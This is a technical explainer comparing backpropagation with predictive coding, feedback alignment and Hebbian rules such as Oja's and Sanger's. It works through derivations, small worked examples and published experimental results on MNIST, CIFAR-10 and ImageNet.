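Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022) reach a related result in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning* by considering the size of the weight changes. Ordinary gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, while implicit gradient descent uses the slope at the weights it is about to reach. The implicit method is equivalent to choosing new weights that make the loss small without moving far from the old ones. Settling does something similar, because smaller prediction errors also mean smaller weight changes.

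The equivalence holds for one training example at a time, with particular weightings of the energy terms and with each update divided by the squared length of the presynaptic activity. In the chain, dividing the updates this way gives new weights of 0.9 and 2.22. The next forward pass then reproduces the settled hidden value of 0.9 and outputs the target, 2. In experiments by Alonso and colleagues, predictive coding was more stable across learning rates than backpropagation and converged faster with small batches. With large batches, the two performed about equally well.

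The correction matters most where gradients almost vanish. In a chain of three weights, all 0.01, with input 1 and target 1, backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the product of the other two, which is 0.0001. In predictive coding, the target raises the last hidden value to about 0.01, so the last weight changes about 100 times as much. Innocenti finds more generally that, in fully connected networks, predictive coding learns on a surface less prone to vanishing gradients than the ordinary loss.

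### Do the final weights differ too?

A different path need not lead to a different destination, but in deep linear networks it usually does. When backpropagation takes very small steps, the matrix

Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ

keeps its initial value throughout training. The update equations in the paper by Oliviers and colleagues imply that predictive coding changes it. The upper layer's update adds εₗxₗᵀ and its transpose to the first term, and the lower layer's update adds εₗ(Wₗxₗ₋₁)ᵀ and its transpose to the second. Since xₗ − Wₗxₗ₋₁ is the prediction error εₗ, the difference grows by 2εₗεₗᵀ per unit of learning rate. Predictive coding therefore moves weight towards the upper layers for as long as the hidden errors last.

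In the two-weight chain, predictive coding in very small steps ends with weights near 0.92 and 2.18, compared with 0.93 and 2.15 for backpropagation. The gap depends on the errors that accumulate during training.

The difference between predictive coding and backpropagation can become much larger when the network cannot fit its data. In a linear network with one output, the settled energy equals the loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights, which for the chain is 1 plus the square of the second weight. Suppose the same input appears equally often with targets of 1 and 3. The loss is lowest for any pair of weights whose product is 2, and backpropagation stops there. Predictive coding can still lower its energy by raising the second weight and reducing the first. Without weight decay, the weights keep drifting slowly while the output stays near 2.

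### When predictive coding needs fewer updates

Oliviers and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to reproduce a fixed random linear map. One appendix describes the map as low-rank, meaning its outputs vary in only a few directions, but the paper's sampling method would almost always produce a full-rank map. The networks had 20 inputs, 20 outputs and between one and eight hidden layers, and the width of a single hidden layer varied between 15 and 40. Predictive coding and backpropagation started from the same weights and received the same batches, and each used the best learning rate from its own search. Predictive coding reached a lower error in fewer updates, and did best in deep networks whose initial weights preserved the size of the activities from layer to layer.

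Target alignment depends strongly on the initial weights. The next table shows the alignment after one update in linear networks 512 neurons wide. Kaiming initialisation, the default in PyTorch, shrinks the squared length of the activity to about a third at each layer of such a network.

| Hidden layers | Size-preserving: backpropagation | Size-preserving: predictive coding | Kaiming: backpropagation | Kaiming: predictive coding |
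|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

With 12 hidden layers and Kaiming weights, predictive coding does worse than backpropagation and varies widely between runs. The activities become so small that the settled values no longer resemble the forward-pass values, and their dot product, xₗ₋₁ · hₗ₋₁, is sometimes negative. The loss function also matters. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ordinary predictive coding had slightly lower alignment than backpropagation on MNIST (0.95 against 0.98 in the wider of two networks).

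Oliviers and colleagues also prove that rescaling each layer's update can make the alignment perfect. The scaling factor is one number per layer for single examples. For batches, it is a matrix that removes correlations between examples, and they acknowledge that this operation is not local. The rescaled rule sped up training with batches of 64 but helped little at first with single examples, so perfect alignment on one example does not guarantee fast learning over many.

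The advantage extends to some nonlinear networks. Oliviers and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs from three datasets, using two depths and three sizes of the narrowest layer. After 250 or 300 updates, predictive coding had lower error than backpropagation in all 18 configurations, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, and its lead was largest in the deeper networks. These results show that predictive coding needs fewer updates early in training, but each update required 100 settling steps, so they don't show that it needs less computation.

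Song, Millidge and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, predictive coding's test error fell faster than backpropagation's in a 15-layer network, and the gap grew with depth. Predictive coding also did better when training used one example at a time, alternated between two tasks, periodically changed the meaning of the labels or had little data. The researchers gave most of these classifiers 32 neurons in each hidden layer because large networks exceed 95% accuracy on this dataset whichever rule trains them.

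### Evidence from human and animal learning

Song, Millidge and colleagues also compared the two rules with existing behavioural data. In one experiment, 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force acted in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After the learned compensation had worn off, participants sometimes met the "blue" force on a red background. This changed how they compensated on the next blue trial, even though the background had not been blue when they met the force.

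In the model, a hidden neuron for the blue context connects to the output for the blue force. Backpropagation cannot change this connection on a red trial, because the presynaptic blue neuron has zero activity. In predictive coding, the unexpected force activates the blue neuron during settling, so its outgoing weights can change. In a simulation of rat conditioning, feedback also changes learning about an absent stimulus.

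A second experiment used brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to pay. The better option sometimes switched. After a loss, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which tracks expected reward, suggested that people had lowered their estimate of the chosen option's value and raised their estimate of the other's. A predictive coding network with one hidden neuron reproduced this pattern, but the same network trained by backpropagation did not.

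The failure of backpropagation is more informative than the success of predictive coding. Each comparison had four data points, and Song, Millidge and colleagues fitted four quantities for each rule, including the scaling of the model's output. Backpropagation missed the pattern even with this many fitted quantities. But the networks were minimal and feedforward, and under backpropagation they had no way for feedback to activate an absent context. A recurrent network trained by backpropagation could in principle learn to do this through its ordinary activity. Earlier Bayesian models had also explained these data. The experiments therefore support inference before learning more strongly than they support predictive coding in particular.

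### Scaling to deep networks and large datasets

Predictive coding should help most in deep networks, but these were also the hardest to train with it. Innocenti identifies two causes. First, the energy becomes harder to minimise as networks grow wider and especially deeper, because it is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so the network takes many steps to settle. Second, activations in the forward pass tend to vanish or explode with depth. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) also describes how errors can become too small for the computer's numerical precision as they pass down through the network.

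Innocenti's remedy, μPC, is based on a method for scaling networks trained by backpropagation. It adds scaling factors that keep the activities at a stable size as the network grows, and it uses residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. These changes made it possible to train networks of up to 128 layers with little tuning. However, the tasks were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which much shallower networks can learn.

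The same kind of scaling brings predictive coding closer to backpropagation. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) prove in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that, for linear networks, the scalings that keep learning stable while letting hidden features change are the same for both rules. Under these scalings, the factor that divides the loss approaches 1 as the network widens. The relative difference between the two rules' gradients is at most proportional to depth divided by width, so it approaches zero as width grows relative to depth. In experiments, the gradients were also closely aligned in wide convolutional networks and wide transformers, the architecture behind language models.

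Results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, suggest the same. Kerjan and colleagues trained a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size images. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions on 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. They describe this as the first predictive coding network at ImageNet scale, although *Predictive Coding*, a 2022 survey by Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, reports that a modified network achieved "acceptable results" there in 2018. Kerjan and colleagues used equilibrium propagation with small nudges both towards the target and away from it, which approximates gradient descent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, this clearly outperformed setting the output directly to a point closer to the target. The ImageNet result therefore shows that predictive coding networks can learn at this scale, but not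 that prospective configuration helps them do so.

*A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) describes a method that sends the output error directly to every layer instead of passing it down one layer at a time. In linear networks with one or two hidden layers, the method settles at the same activities as predictive coding, but in deeper networks the two can settle at different activities. On MNIST the method reached 97.3% accuracy, and the trained weights gave 97.5% when used in an ordinary predictive coding network. The method also moves the output towards the target in stages. Adding these stages to ordinary predictive coding produced most of the improvement, so the direct error signal was not the main cause. Fayyazi and colleagues tested only fully connected networks on two small tasks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

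Predictive coding with full settling and a fixed target has not yet achieved a competitive result on ImageNet, and no one has yet used predictive coding to train a competitive large language model. Innocenti concludes that competing with backpropagation at scale will require more expressive architectures and hardware designed for settling.

### What the differences mean for explaining trained networks

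If predictive coding learns better because its updates differ from the gradient, that difference also makes it a worse explanation of weights learned by backpropagation. After the bear's first silent visit to the river, a network trained by backpropagation predicts the salmon at 0.80. Predictive coding gives 0.97, which is a better prediction for the bear but doesn't match what that network learned. An explanation of a trained model has to reproduce its interference and forgetting as well as its successes.

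How far predictive coding departs from backpropagation depends on the network. In deep, narrow networks, it can take a substantially different path and end at different weights, so its advantages there make it a worse explanation of what backpropagation learns. In very wide networks with stable scaling, it makes nearly the same updates as backpropagation and can describe the trained model about as well as gradient descent does.

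## Why can a network learn when errors return through random weights?

Predictive coding still needs upward and downward connections with matching weights. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can learn without this match through feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) then sent the output error directly to each hidden layer, using a separate random matrix for each one.

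These methods differ from backpropagation only in the error signal of a hidden layer. As before, r is the output error, and B is a fixed random matrix:

| Rule | Error signal δₗ of a hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) |
| Feedback alignment | f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) |
| Direct feedback alignment | f′(zₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ r) |

All three rules then change the weights by ΔWₗ = ηδₗhₗ₋₁ᵀ, and all three give the output layer its true gradient update. With only one hidden layer, the two feedback methods are identical.

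At the start of training, the random feedback carries no information about how a hidden neuron affects the output. It becomes useful because the forward weights adapt to it during training.

### How the forward weights come to match the feedback

Take a linear network with one hidden layer, h = W₁x and y = W₂h. Backpropagation gives the hidden layer the error W₂ᵀr, and feedback alignment gives it Br. The false error lies within 90 degrees of the true one when their inner product is positive:

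rᵀW₂Br > 0

A small step along Br then still lowers the loss. Suppose that both weight matrices start at zero and that learning takes small steps. Alignment develops as follows:

1. Each change to the first layer is ηBrxᵀ. The first layer's weights therefore build up to W₁ = BM, where M is the sum of ηrxᵀ over the examples so far.
2. Each change to the second layer is ηrhᵀ. Since h = BMx, this equals ηrxᵀMᵀBᵀ, so the second layer's weights build up to W₂ = ABᵀ for some matrix A.
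3. The true hidden error W₂ᵀr is now BAᵀr, while the false one is Br. They point the same way if A is a multiple of the identity matrix.

A is rarely so simple, but it never turns the error r by more than 90 degrees. A is the sum of each change in M multiplied by Mᵀ, so A + Aᵀ = MMᵀ. This gives rᵀAr = ½‖Mᵀr‖², which is never negative. If the columns of B are perpendicular and equally long, rᵀW₂Br is a positive multiple of rᵀAr, so the false error never points more than 90 degrees from the true one. Random columns nearly meet both conditions when there are many more hidden neurons than outputs.

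*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) used an equivalent relation to prove that the error falls to zero. The proof assumes that the network is linear and starts from zero weights, that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the matrix B has independent columns.

The 2016 paper showed this process by training one layer at a time with the other frozen, first W₁, then W₂, then W₁ again. The second round on W₁ worked because information about B had by then passed through W₁ into W₂. When both layers learned together, the angle between the two errors started near 90 degrees and shrank but never reached zero. The loss still fell as quickly as with backpropagation. On MNIST, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons reached a test error of 2.1% with random feedback, compared with 2.4% with backpropagation.

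In simulations from small starting weights, Lillicrap and colleagues found that the error sent back through random weights was closer in direction to the second-order Gauss–Newton step than to the backpropagated error. The angle that remains between it and the backpropagated error is therefore not necessarily a defect.

### Feedback with the wrong sign

In the two-weight chain from the first section, B is a single number b. The table compares training in very small steps from the same starting weights, 0.5 and 2, towards the target of 2.

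| Rule | Initial change to first weight | Final first weight | Final second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 0.93 | 2.15 |
| Feedback alignment, b = 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.26 |
| Feedback alignment, b = −1 | −1 | −2.43 | −0.82 |

With b = −1, the first weight initially moves the wrong way, and the output falls from 1 to about −1.7. Once the first weight is negative, the second weight falls too and eventually becomes negative. The feedback then has the right sign, and the output climbs to 2. All three networks end up computing the same function, but the sign of b determines whether the chain learns it with two positive weights or two negative ones.

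Nøkland saw a similar effect in a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. He froze the first hidden layer at random weights and trained the rest by backpropagation until the training error was about 5%. When he unfroze the first layer and trained it by direct feedback alignment, the error rose before falling to zero. Backpropagation also brought the error to zero.

The recovery happens only if the upper layers can change. If the chain's second weight stayed at 2 with b = −1, the loss would keep growing. Nøkland notes that neither feedback method improves a hidden layer when the layers above it do not adapt, whereas backpropagation can. Freezing the upper layers therefore reveals a difference between the feedback methods and backpropagation, even where they reach the same accuracy with all layers trained.

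### First align, then fit

If the output weights have to resemble random feedback, it is not obvious how they can also fit the data. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020) answered this in *Align, then memorise* for networks with a few hidden neurons, one output and very many inputs. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights.

Learning had two phases. In the first, the student's output weights grew in the direction of the feedback vector until the hidden layer's updates pointed along the true gradient. By then, the output weights were little more than a copy of the random feedback, and the test error had stopped falling. In the second phase, the output weights became less aligned with the feedback so that the student could fit the teacher, and the error fell to zero.

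Both goals are compatible because different weights can compute the same function. If a neuron's activation function is S-shaped and symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Backpropagation can end at any of these equivalent solutions, depending on the starting weights, while random feedback leads to the one that best matches the feedback vector, as it did in the chain.

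ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, lack this symmetry, so the student needs enough feedback weights that already have the right signs. Extra neurons make this more likely, so they help even when the task does not require them. For a teacher with two hidden neurons and positive output weights, a student with two hidden neurons has a 25% chance of drawing suitable signs, while a student with eight has a 96% chance.

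Refinetti and colleagues found the same selection effect in four-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When networks had different starting weights but shared feedback matrices, the cosine similarity between their final weight vectors was between 0.5 and 1. With backpropagation, it was at most 0.01. Some of this difference may be due only to the order of the neurons. Two backpropagation runs can learn the same features in different neurons, which makes their weights look unrelated, while shared feedback gives each neuron the same role in each run.

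In these deeper networks, the lower layers went through the two phases before the higher ones. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the second layer's alignment peaked after about 1,000 passes through the data and the third layer's after about 2,000. The last layer's alignment was still rising when training ended.

### Why convolutional and deep networks align poorly

With direct feedback and zero starting weights, the middle layers of a deep linear network build up to

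Wₗ = BₗAₗBₗ₋₁ᵀ

Good alignment requires each Aₗ to be close to a multiple of the identity. Refinetti and colleagues show that this condition fails when errors at different outputs are correlated or differ greatly in size. With a single output, Aₗ is a number, so the problem doesn't arise.

The layer's weights must also be able to take the form BₗBₗ₋₁ᵀ, and those of a convolutional layer usually cannot. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so its full weight matrix consists mostly of zeros and repeated blocks, a structure that a product of random matrices lacks.

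Small convolutional networks can still learn when errors return through random weights. Nøkland reported a CIFAR-10 test error of 26.9% with direct feedback alignment and 22.5% with backpropagation. The gap grows with depth and task difficulty. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained networks with one to four convolutional layers and found that alignment in the deepest network rose and then stalled. They attribute this to updates that keep pointing in similar directions. Over 100 training steps, backpropagation's updates spanned almost 100 effective dimensions, while those of feedback alignment ended at 12.

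Boeshertz and colleagues tested this explanation with Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions within an update equal strength. Muon raised the four-layer network's accuracy from 58.3% to 69.8%. Limiting it to fewer directions reduced the benefit, and adding random noise to an ordinary optimiser did not reproduce it. On ImageNet, feedback alignment trained AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, to only 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Normalising the activities raised this to 11.3%, and adding Muon raised it to 20.2%. Both changes leave the shared filters in place, so filter sharing cannot be the only obstacle.

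### Weight decay can make the weights match

The feedback weights can also learn. Kolen and Pollack observed in 1994 that identical changes and weight decay will bring them into line with the forward weights, as with the paired connections in predictive coding. In the notation of the first section,

ΔWₗ₊₁ = ηδₗ₊₁hₗᵀ − γWₗ₊₁

ΔBₗ₊₁ᵀ = ηδₗ₊₁hₗᵀ − γBₗ₊₁ᵀ

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the learning signal, so the difference between W and Bᵀ is multiplied by 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.01, 37% of the initial difference remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Without weight decay, the difference would never shrink.

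Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, designed a circuit in which each connection computes its own change. A feedback connection already receives the error δₗ₊₁ as input. The forward neuron hₗ sends it a second signal, and multiplying the two gives the required update. The forward and feedback connections must still have the same learning rates and decay rates. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) says this constraint is as biologically suspect as exact weight symmetry, although the rule tolerates some noise.

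Akrout and colleagues also proposed the weight mirror, which learns the feedback weights during separate periods of random activity. If a layer's neurons fire independently with equal variance, the product of their activity x and the response Wx, written xxᵀWᵀ, is on average proportional to Wᵀ. Hebbian learning in the feedback connections therefore builds up a copy of the forward weights, while weight decay removes the random starting values.

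The next table shows their error rates on ImageNet for two residual networks. In sign-symmetry, the feedback weights share only the signs of the forward weights.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| Sign-symmetry | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4% | 98.9% |

In ResNet-50, the Kolen–Pollack errors aligned almost exactly with the backpropagated ones within 20 passes through the data. With plain feedback alignment, the angle between the errors and the backpropagated ones stayed above 80 degrees in most layers. Faster weight decay makes the Kolen–Pollack errors align sooner but can interfere with learning, and Akrout and colleagues have not proved that a good balance always exists.

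### Nonlinear feedback

A fixed matrix weights the output error the same way for every input, but in a nonlinear network a hidden neuron's effect on the output changes with the input. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each matrix with a small two-layer network that learns to predict the label from the hidden layer's activity. The small network's derivatives with respect to that activity then convert the output error into a hidden error.

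Lin and colleagues divided most of their larger networks into modules. Each module uses ordinary backpropagation internally and receives direct feedback from the output. The table gives test accuracies, including those of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images.

| Network and dataset | Modules | Backpropagation | Direct feedback | Nonlinear direct feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Not divided | 91.0% | 80.7% | 87.4% |
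| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.2% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.2% | 60.6% | 81.5% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 92.3% | 28.8% | 91.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 92.3% | 24.3% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet | 3 | 69.2% | 44.2% | 61.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 3 | 73.6% | 0.7% | 66.3% |

The ImageNet results are a large improvement on direct feedback alignment, but with only three modules, backpropagation still carries errors through much of the network. The gap widens when the modules are smaller. In ResNet-32 with four modules, learned linear feedback networks of the same size reached 81.0% on CIFAR-10, so most of the improvement from 72.7% to 85.4% did not require nonlinear feedback.

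Lin and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared their activity with recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. The task required attending to either the colour or the motion of a display, depending on a cue. They measured the distance between the two patterns of activity after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. Networks trained with either backpropagation or nonlinear feedback moved closer to the recordings as task accuracy improved, and at high accuracy those trained with nonlinear feedback were closer. The comparison used one dataset and three training runs per rule. Much of the similarity may come from the task itself, since it increased with accuracy under both rules.

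### Errors that arrive late

Feedback alignment normally assumes that each error is paired with the activity that caused it. In a brain, the error arrives later, when the input may have changed. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) modelled a network whose activities and weights all change continuously, with no separate learning phase. Its feedback weights are also learned, so the model is closer to Kolen–Pollack than to fixed random feedback.

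If an input lasts time T and its error arrives with a delay Δ, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to the time they overlap, T − |Δ|. For a 50-millisecond input, a 20-millisecond delay leaves 60% of the useful update, and a delay of 50 milliseconds or more leaves none. Delays accumulate when errors travel layer by layer, and deeper networks needed longer inputs to learn reliably.

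For 50-millisecond inputs, learning became robust only when a synapse combined activity and error over more than about two seconds. That is within the biological range of roughly 0.3 to 10 seconds that Bacvanski and colleagues cite. Their tests were small, however. One used MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, which a linear classifier already labels with over 89% accuracy, so success there is weak evidence of learning in deep layers. The model also treats early and late errors almost alike, whereas an eligibility trace requires the activity to come before the error.

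### What angles and accuracies reveal

A small step of fixed length reduces the loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between that step and a gradient step. At 80 degrees, the reduction is about 17% of what a gradient step of the same length would achieve. As *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* points out, unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are about 90 degrees apart, so an angle below 90 degrees can show that two updates are related. It does not show that they are equal, which the first test requires.

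An average over layers can hide large differences in how closely feedback alignment's updates match the true gradient. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, measured an average cosine of 0.23 between the two in a network with four residual blocks, but the cosine ranged from 0.95 in the block nearest the output to 0.01 in the block nearest the input. With direct feedback, the true gradient in the deeper blocks became so small that its measured direction was numerical noise.

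Accuracy can be equally misleading. Hao and colleagues found that feedback alignment in a network with two residual blocks reached 34.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an average cosine of 0.48. Training only the other layers and leaving the blocks at their random starting weights gave 34.9%. Backpropagation reached 60.7%, so the blocks could have learned something useful. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that very wide networks can reach zero training error under feedback alignment even if their forward and feedback weights never align.

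On the second test, fixed random feedback can lead to different final weights even when the network computes the same function. Those weights also depend on the random feedback matrix B, as in W₂ = ABᵀ. A network trained by backpropagation has no such matrix, so feedback alignment cannot explain why its weights took their particular values. Kolen–Pollack learning comes closer because, once B matches Wᵀ, each update is the same as the one backpropagation with weight decay would make from the current weights. But its early updates differ, and in a network with many solutions, that may be enough to lead to a different one.

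## What can Hebbian learning find without an error signal?

Feedback alignment gives every hidden neuron a distorted error signal. A purely Hebbian layer gets none, so what it learns can depend only on its inputs and starting weights. In some networks, Hebbian learning reaches the same solution as gradient descent, but in others it produces features that are useless for the task, because the inputs that vary most are not the ones the task depends on.

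### Why the plain rule diverges

Take a single linear neuron with output y = wᵀx and inputs that average zero. The Hebbian rule changes its weights by ηyx. Averaged over the data, this change is ηCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Baldi and Sadowski solve the resulting equation for k passes through the data, with one averaged update per pass:

w(k) = (I + ηC)ᵏ w(0)

The weights generally grow exponentially. Suppose the neuron has two independent inputs with variances of 9 and 1, and η is 0.01. Each pass multiplies the first weight by 1.09 and the second by 1.01. After 100 passes, the first weight is about 5,500 times its starting value and the second is only 2.7 times its starting value. The weight vector is now far too long, but it points almost exactly along the input with the larger variance.

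Ordinary weight decay cannot stabilise this neuron. If the decay is weaker than the growth along the first input, that weight still grows without bound, and if the decay is stronger, both weights shrink to zero. The anti-Hebbian rule also drives the weights to zero, because it performs gradient descent on the squared output.

### Oja's rule and the first principal component

The rule that Erkki Oja published in 1982 keeps the direction and controls the length. Start with a weight vector of length 1, take a Hebbian step to w + ηyx, and divide by the new length. For a small learning rate, the new length is about 1 + ηy², so dividing by it is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy². Dropping terms in η² leaves

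Δw = ηy(x − yw)

The correction −ηy²w is a form of weight decay that strengthens as the neuron becomes more active. Each connection's update depends only on its input, the neuron's output and its current weight, so the rule is strictly local.

To see where the rule ends up, average it over the data and treat learning as continuous:

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components of the data, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. Let λ₁ be the largest, and write aᵢ for the part of w that lies along component i. Then

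daᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − s)aᵢ

where s = wᵀCw is the neuron's average squared output. Since s is the same for every component, it cancels when we compare two of them:

d/dt (aᵢ/a₁) = −(λ₁ − λᵢ)(aᵢ/a₁)

Every other component therefore shrinks exponentially relative to the first. The length obeys d‖w‖²/dt = 2s(1 − ‖w‖²), so it approaches 1. The weight vector converges to the first principal component, with either sign, from any starting point that overlaps with it. The other components are also stationary points, but they are unstable because any overlap with the first component grows.

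Several neurons that all followed Oja's rule would learn the same component. Terence Sanger's 1989 extension prevents this by putting the neurons in order:

Δwᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − Σₖ≤ᵢ yₖwₖ)

The first neuron follows Oja's rule. The second learns from the input minus the first neuron's contribution, so it finds the direction with the next largest variance, and so on. Perin and colleagues note that the layer converges to the principal components. This makes learning less local, because each connection now needs the weights and outputs of other neurons in its layer, or a circuit that supplies the sum of their contributions.

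### Where gradient descent finds the same solution

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. A linear autoencoder with k hidden neurons minimizes its error by keeping the k directions with the most variance, since its error is the variance it discards. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that the error has no other minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Backpropagation and Sanger's rule therefore learn the same subspace, which is spanned by the first k principal components.

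The match is even closer when the autoencoder uses the transpose of its encoding weights W for decoding. Let y = Wx be the hidden activity and e = x − Wᵀy the reconstruction error. Gradient descent on half the squared error gives

ΔW = η(yeᵀ + (We)xᵀ)

Written out, the first term is η(yxᵀ − yyᵀW). This is Oja's subspace rule, which is Sanger's rule with the sum taken over all the neurons. The second term contains We = (I − WWᵀ)y, which is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. At such weights, gradient descent and Oja's subspace rule make identical updates. With very small steps, both rules keep the rows perpendicular and of length 1, so if two networks start from the same such weights and each rule trains one of them, they follow the same path to the same weights and representations.

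From other starting points, the two rules can find the same subspace but represent it with different axes. An autoencoder with separate decoding weights can also stretch its hidden code, as long as the decoder undoes the stretching. The shared solution is therefore a subspace, and only Sanger's rule finds the individual components.

### When the largest variance is irrelevant

In an autoencoder the target is the input itself, so a Hebbian layer already receives it. In classification, the layer has no signal showing which input predicts the label, so it can discard that input. Suppose the input with variance 1 is the label, either +1 or −1, and the input with variance 9 is independent noise. Oja's rule converges to the weights (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the neuron outputs only noise, and a classifier that reads this output is right half the time.

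Supervised gradient descent on the same neuron has the average update

Δw = η(E[tx] − Cw)

where t is the label and E the average over the data. The noise weight changes by −9ηw₁ and the label weight by η(1 − w₂), so the weights converge to (0, 1) and every answer is correct. The two solutions are perpendicular. If the task were to report the noise instead, gradient descent would converge to (1, 0), while Oja's rule would give the same weights as before.

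The result of Oja's rule also depends on the units of measurement. Dividing the noise input by 4 reduces its variance from 9 to 9/16, and Oja's rule then finds the label. Any agreement with supervised learning may therefore come from the scaling of the data.

The neuron fails under Oja's rule because it lacks information about the target, not because the update is Hebbian. Baldi and Sadowski also analyse a Hebbian update in which the target replaces the neuron's own output, so that the average change is ηE[tx]. In this example, only the label weight grows, without limit but in the right direction.

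### Edge detectors from natural images

Principal components depend only on variances and correlations. A nonlinear Hebbian rule can respond to other statistics by replacing the output y with some function g(y):

Δw = ηg(y)x

with the length of w held at 1. On average, this rule climbs the gradient of E[G(y)], where G is a function whose derivative is g. If g(y) = y, the rule maximises variance and finds the first principal component. If the data have first been whitened, so that every direction has variance 1, the linear rule has no preferred direction, but g(y) = y³ favours directions in which y⁴ is large on average. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) variable with variance 1, that average is 3. For a variable that is zero 90% of the time and ±√10 otherwise, the variance is still 1 but the average is 10.

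A filter that matches a short edge responds weakly to most patches of a photograph and strongly to a few. Nonlinear Hebbian rules can find filters with this response pattern, so on whitened natural images they tend to produce Gabor-like filters, small striped patches that respond to edges at one place and angle. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns, as do first-layer neurons in many image classifiers trained by backpropagation. Hyvärinen and Oja showed in 1998 that nonlinear Hebbian rules can perform independent component analysis, which separates a signal into statistically independent sources.

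This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because too many methods produce it. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) cites work on image patches that fade out towards their borders. Groups of principal components from such patches span Gabor-like filters that resemble those of independent component analysis. Correlations between pixels may therefore be enough to produce such filters, without the higher-order statistics that a nonlinear rule detects.

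Edge filters also don't guarantee useful learning. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks with a hard winner-take-all rule, in which only the most active neuron learns. The networks developed Gabor-like filters in the first layer and in deeper ones. On CIFAR-10, a single such layer gave 62.7% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for random weights and 72.4% for backpropagation.

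Features in deeper layers are more informative. Passi and colleagues built an 11-layer network in which fixed edge filters alternate with learned connections that mix their outputs. Working from the bottom up, they set the learned connections to the principal components of each layer's input. The fixed edge filters are not evidence of learning, but later layers came to respond to textures and shapes.

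In a matching task, people judged which of two groups of images resembled a third group that strongly or weakly activated one last-layer channel. They were right 87% of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 unlabelled images, 68% for an untrained network and 96% for a supervised network trained on a million images. Accuracy was 60% when only the last layer used principal components, so the improvement depended on learning throughout the network. The task shows that people can recognise the features, but not that backpropagation would learn the same ones.

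### Why deep layers need a learning channel

Baldi and Sadowski study stacks of layers trained by local rules from the input upwards. Given the activity of the layer below, each neuron learns independently of its neighbours, so the problem reduces to how a single neuron learns. They consider rules that are polynomials in the local variables. The Hebbian rule has degree two, and Oja's correction adds a term of degree three.

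The targets do not appear in the learning rule below the top layer, whichever polynomial the network uses. The lower weights depend only on the inputs, the rule and the starting weights, so changing every label in the dataset would not change them. The weights that minimise the loss usually depend on the labels, so a rule without access to the labels cannot find the best deep weights for every task, except by luck. Baldi and Sadowski apply this conclusion to the neocognitron, Kunihiko Fukushima's early convolutional network, which was meant to learn its features through a kind of Hebbian mechanism.

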